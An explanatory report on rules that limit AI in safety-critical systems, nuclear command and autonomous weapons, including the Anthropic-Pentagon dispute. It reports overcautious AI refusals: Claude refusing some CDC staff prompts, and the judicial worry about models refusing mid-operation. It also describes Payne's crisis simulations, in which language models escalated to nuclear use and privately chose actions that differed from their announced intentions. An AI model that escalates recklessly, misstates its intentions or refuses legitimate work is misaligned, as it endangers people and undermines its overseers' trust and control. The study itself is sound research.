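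Some AI companies set stricter terms than governments do. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, prohibits activities that risk death or injury, including those related to operating critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery. It makes no exception for uses with a human in the loop. Read literally, it might bar a model that only advises a crane operator.

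OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies instead prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. A power company could therefore ask a model which circuit to switch off, as long as a person reviewed the answer.

These policies are contract terms that companies can change at any time. They are hard to enforce when customers run a model on their own computers, as Llama's users can, because the developer never sees how they use it. A plant that trains its own small network has no such contract.

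### Who or what has to surround the AI

| Rules | Force | What they exclude | What they want around the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial guidance | Advice | Language models making safety decisions | A human in the loop for active control, and a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control |
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | No safety component as such | A person who can override and stop the system |
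| EASA | Guidance and proposals | Learned components at assurance levels A and B, for now | A person who decides or can override |
| TR 5469 | Information | Nothing outright | Evidence that suits the role, with conventional safety functions as one option |
| Llama 4 policy | Contract | Operating infrastructure, transport or heavy machinery | Not applicable |
| OpenAI policy | Contract | High-stakes decisions without review | A person who reviews the decision |

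Four of these six sets of rules call for a person, and only the industrial guidance clearly calls for a fallback that could be a logical system. Engineers can calculate how often an independent trip will fail, but owners rarely know how often an operator will catch a model's mistakes. The rules therefore rely most on human oversight, which has weaker evidence behind it. One reason may be that they have to cover hiring software and medical scanners as well as reactors, and hiring has no equivalent of a pressure limit that a logical system could enforce.

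### Too loose or too strict

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the aviation rules allow AI too large a role. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. That position would rule out Level 2 as well as Level 3. But pilots must already follow TCAS, a logical system, even when a controller tells them otherwise. The association's objection makes more sense for systems nobody can inspect, which it also calls unsuitable.

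Other critics call the rules vague. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI regulation with aviation, where engineers set an acceptable probability of failure for each function based on how critical it is. AI rules have no comparable figure. Regulators could at least use one to reject a model that obviously misses it, but for the most dangerous functions no test could run long enough to show that a model meets it.

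*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also finds that neither EASA's proposal nor ED-324, a forthcoming aviation standard for AI, includes a test of whether the document governing an AI system covers everything it should. A developer could comply with every written rule and still have no rule for a situation that matters.

The EU's own legislators, by contrast, concluded that the AI Act had become too burdensome. They wrote that the old definition of a safety component risked classing more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. That objection is mostly about cost. The more serious objection is that caution keeps out systems that would save lives, as California's freeway ban might do if Waymo's cars turn out to be safer there than human drivers. EASA accepts that some AI could improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't.

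*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the current version of TCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, often gives false alerts, which add to pilots' workload. Its intended replacement is ACAS X, a family of systems that includes ACAS Xu for drones. ACAS X's tables of advice are too big for existing aircraft computers, since even a recent one has only about half a gigabyte of memory. Neural networks can compress the tables, but wrong advice could be catastrophic, so a network doing this job would probably need an assurance level that EASA doesn't yet accept for neural networks.

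Christensen and colleagues studied a way round this called a safety net, which earlier researchers had introduced for ACAS Xu. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table, then compare its answer with the table's for every entry. They store the entries it gets wrong in a small list. In flight, the computer checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it. If the table had a million entries and the network got 97% of them right, the list would hold 30,000.

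The combination gives the same answer as the original table at every entry, however poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the list longer. In simplified versions of the system, the combination used almost a thousand times less space than the table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times less for vertical ones. The guarantee doesn't automatically cover situations between two entries. The full systems' tables may also be up to 10,000 times larger than the ones the researchers compressed.

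The method also needs a complete table of correct answers, which exists for collision avoidance but not for recognizing a child in the road. Where such a table exists, an airline could avoid the learned model by installing a computer with more memory.

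## Whether exclusion can hold in nuclear command and autonomous weapons

A civil regulator can keep learned models out of every airliner in its territory, so no airline loses business to a rival by complying. Armed forces have no regulator above them. A country that keeps AI out of its weapons may lose a war to an enemy that doesn't. Governments have still promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches, but have found it much harder to agree on a similar promise about drones.

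### Promises about nuclear launch

The American promise goes back to 2021, when Chris McGuire, then a White House official, suggested that the United States publicly promise not to let AI decide to use nuclear weapons. He recalls that Defense Department staff found the idea odd because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI make that decision. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review then promised to keep a human in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later that year, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with McGuire and Pranay Vaddi, another former official who worked on arms control.

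In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, which Vaddi wouldn't call an agreement. He still counts it as a win because China rarely commits to anything on nuclear policy. The sentence is narrower than the American promise of 2022 because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command in 2025, but such resolutions are only recommendations.

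President Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A single drone strike would be covered by the first wording but might not be by the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes either wording ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In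 Military Situations*, 2026).

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

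### What a human launch decision rests on

None of these promises keeps AI out of nuclear command. McGuire calls the view that they do "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning and wants to exclude it only from the decision to launch. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations are now a low priority for the Pentagon's AI work, although some work continues on areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

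Suppose satellites detect bright flashes over a missile field. A learned model classifies them as launches, a second model estimates where the missiles will land, and a third ranks the possible responses. The president then has perhaps ten minutes to choose. A human still makes the decision, but everything the president knows about the attack has come through a learned model. If the first model has misclassified sunlight as a launch, the president can correct the error only with evidence that did not come through these models.

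In 1983, Stanislav Petrov could check the satellite warning against ground radar. An AI system that merges satellite and radar data into one estimate could remove that check without anybody noticing. Suppose each of two warning systems shows a false attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will show a false attack on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If they share a model that carries 1% of the errors from one system into the other, this will happen about once in 250 years.

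Leaving AI out of early warning isn't clearly safer, though. Conventional software produced the Soviet false alarm in 1983, and a better classifier might have recognized the reflected sunlight. A sensible rule would allow AI in early warning but require at least one source of evidence that no learned model has processed. Waiting for nuclear explosions before launching would protect people from false warnings, whatever software produced them. The 2022 American wording might support the rule about evidence, since it covers actions "critical to informing" the president, but the 2024 sentence doesn't support it.

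### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, studied how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in a crisis over territory. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

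On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident or an unauthorized action, and only that model was informed.

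At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how far each model went, as a share of the games it played:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

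GPT-5.2's results are the most worrying for anyone testing such a system. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold every time and won six of eight games. An official who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious, even though real nuclear crises usually have deadlines.

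The study has several limits as evidence about real crises. It covers only twenty-one games. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The scenarios also encouraged risk. In one, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and the prompts gave one of the leaders an unpredictable character. No people played the same games for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Models released since Payne's study may behave differently.

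Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so the results matter more for models that advise leaders. A model that never considers a concession when it plays a leader may also omit concessions from the options it gives a real leader, though Payne didn't test models as advisers.

### Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. At a review conference in Geneva that November, the treaty's members instead gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, Anews reports.

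Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't ordered negotiations on one. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 countries had backed a call for negotiations.

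That majority couldn't get its way in Geneva because the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block a decision. In earlier years of the talks, Russia, India and the United States opposed starting negotiations on a new treaty. A treaty without these countries would leave out some of the armed forces most likely to use autonomous weapons, but it might still discourage other countries from buying them.

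The Red Cross would base a weapon's legality mainly on how predictable it is and what it attacks, so a simple automatic gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal. Cummings instead proposes banning a type of technology, generative AI, from weapons.

American policy is looser than either. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the appropriate level can vary by weapon. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

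The government has since pushed for faster adoption. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to *When the court said Orwellian*. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress hasn't passed them.

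### Anthropic's two restrictions

Hegseth's strategy also required every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". No American law bans autonomous weapons outright, so a supplier that accepts this wording can't keep its model out of them.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but refused to lift two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

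This exclusion was narrow, because Claude could analyse the intelligence behind an attack as long as it didn't carry out the attack autonomously. Anthropic also based its objection to autonomous weapons on what current models can do, so better evidence could in principle remove it. Its objection to mass surveillance also concerned civil rights, which a more reliable model wouldn't address.

Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on February 24 that their concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers hadn't raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours,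 OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's argument about control deserves a fair hearing, because elected leaders and the officers under them, not a software company, answer for how a country fights. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says the company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. No commander would want to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack.

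Anthropic replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers. By that account, the company was refusing to sell its product for one purpose, much as a maker of civilian drones might refuse to approve them for carrying bombs. If Michael's account of the phone calls is accurate, the restriction was more intrusive than that.

### Two courts and two statutes

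The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law before her concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that it covers covert acts, but Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.

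The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence before Lin showed that the company can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

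A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail. The law in this case also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority read that phrase to include arranging, operating or controlling the system, whatever the motive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

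The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, although the judges plainly disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports its argument that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

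Katsas's concern is separate from the one about remote access. Anthropic's contract can't stop Claude in the middle of an operation, but Claude's training might, because developers train models to refuse some requests. In a milder case in 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and military users have a different version.

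The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but tests can easily miss rare refusals. By the rule of three, 3,000 realistic requests without a refusal would show only that the model refuses no more than one in 1,000. At that rate, the model could still refuse ten times in an operation with 10,000 requests.

This is a good reason to have a backup for any AI model that an operation depends on, but a poor one for giving the model more authority. Katsas worries that a model will unexpectedly stop, and Anthropic worries that it will unexpectedly attack the wrong target. If nobody can rule out the first mistake, it is hard to see how anybody could rule out the second. Removing a clause from a contract also doesn't change the model's training, so even if the Pentagon won the argument about lawful use, it would still have to test for refusals.

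The dispute shows that one supplier can do little to keep AI out of weapons, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which gives other companies with doubts about their models a strong reason to keep quiet.

### What a rival gains by dropping human approval

People who want to drop human approval in combat usually start by arguing that it is too slow. Suppose ten missiles are flying towards a ship at a kilometre per second, and the ship's radar detects them 20 kilometres away. An officer who needs five seconds to approve each shot can approve at most four before the missiles arrive. If the enemy also lets its weapons choose their own targets, it can change its attack faster than the officer can respond.

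But speed is an argument for automation, and automation does not require a learned model. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without approval for each shot. It uses radar and rules that engineers wrote, and the captain decides when to switch it on, so anyone who wants dangerous decisions under human or logical control can accept it.

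Jamming is a better argument for learned models. If the enemy blocks the radio signal a pilot uses to steer a drone, the drone could return home or hold its fire. That would protect civilians, but it would also let the enemy defeat a whole fleet with a transmitter. To carry on alone, the drone has to recognize a tank in a camera image, and nobody can write a complete rule for that. Requiring human approval also limits how many drones a force can use, since 100 trained operators can't closely supervise 10,000 drones.

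A simple game shows how these advantages could defeat an agreement. Two rival countries each decide whether to keep human approval. The numbers rank the outcomes for one of them, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps approval | 3 | 1 |
| Country drops it | 4 | 2 |

The country gains one point by dropping approval, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop approval and end up with 2 points each instead of the 3 they would have had if both had kept it.

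The result depends on the assumption that dropping approval gives an advantage. Suppose the autonomous weapons are so unreliable that a country using them loses two points. A country that drops approval then scores 2 or 0, while one that keeps it still scores 3 or 1, so each country should keep approval even if its rival doesn't.

Unreliable weapons can easily do that much harm. If a drone mistakes one friendly vehicle in 100 for an enemy one, a force whose drones pass 1,000 friendly vehicles a day will attack ten of its own each day. An enemy who discovers what causes these mistakes can make them more frequent. Even inspectable rules can fail this way. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile.

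Both sides also share a risk of escalation. When a person approves each attack, the delay gives someone time to notice a mistake or explain it to the enemy. Two automated forces could exchange several rounds of fire before anyone knew that the first shot was an error. In Payne's simulations, 86% of the games included at least one accident, and the other side could not tell that it was an accident. The figure is only illustrative, because Payne chose how often accidents would happen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects fatal AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces a change, and told VOA that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how such mistakes could start or widen a war.

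A commander who compares weapons may also overlook the harm from escalation, because much of it falls on other people. A faster drone helps the unit that uses it win today's battle, but it also raises the risk of a wider war for both countries. Liao says China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents, and American officials say similar things.

A country with missile submarines gains almost nothing by automating nuclear launch, because the submarines would survive a surprise attack and its leaders could take time to decide and still retaliate. A government that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first minutes of an attack has more reason to automate. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. ChinaTalk draws the same contrast in its introduction to an interview,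 writing that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't.

Two developments could make the nuclear promise harder to keep. AI may become good enough at analysing ocean sensor data to find submarines, which would take away the time submarines provide. Payne also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it leaves people less control. A government in a crisis might find that attractive, even though having less control would make a false alarm deadlier.

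### Checking a promise about software

In the game, each country might keep human approval if it could see that its rival was doing the same. Arms control treaties have often relied on this kind of checking. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and the New START treaty let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's bases and count the warheads on a missile.

A drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and the difference may be one setting in its software. An inspector who read the code couldn't know whether it was changed afterward. Few governments would allow the inspection anyway, because an enemy could use the code to learn how to jam or deceive the weapon. Vaddi says the US-China statement on nuclear weapons will be meaningful only if each country understands how the other uses AI in its armed forces, which both keep secret.

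Even an AI supplier can't check whether military customers follow its restrictions. Anthropic could not see the prompts that military users gave Claude, and its restrictions were purely contractual, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. If the Pentagon had accepted the ban on using Claude for autonomous warfare and then broken it, the company might never have found out.

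The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each time a weapon attacked, its owner would save a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. The owner would then calculate a short code from the record, called a cryptographic hash, and give only the code to an international body. The body could learn nothing useful about the attack from the code, but changing even one character of the record would change the code. If somebody later alleged that an attack had happened without human approval, the body could ask for its record and check it against the code.

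This would make it hard to invent an approval afterwards. A country could still leave an attack out of its records, although an attack with witnesses but no matching code would look suspicious. The record also can't show whether the operator thought about the decision. An officer who approved 200 targets in an hour without examining any of them would leave 200 valid records, unless the rules set a minimum time for each decision.

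Restrictions on hardware are easier to inspect than restrictions on software. Countries could agree not to build certain weapons, such as small drones designed to hunt people, or they could require a physical switch that disconnects a weapon's trigger unless a radio signal arrives. An inspector can examine the switch without reading the targeting software. But a mechanic could remove the switch once a war began, and the country would have a strong reason to do so if an enemy jammed the signal.

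Nuclear launch may again be the easier case. A country could require two officers to turn separate keys that no computer can turn for them, and show a foreign inspector the mechanism without revealing its war plans. The inspection would be good evidence that people carry out the launch, but the inspector would learn nothing about the software used to warn them of an attack.
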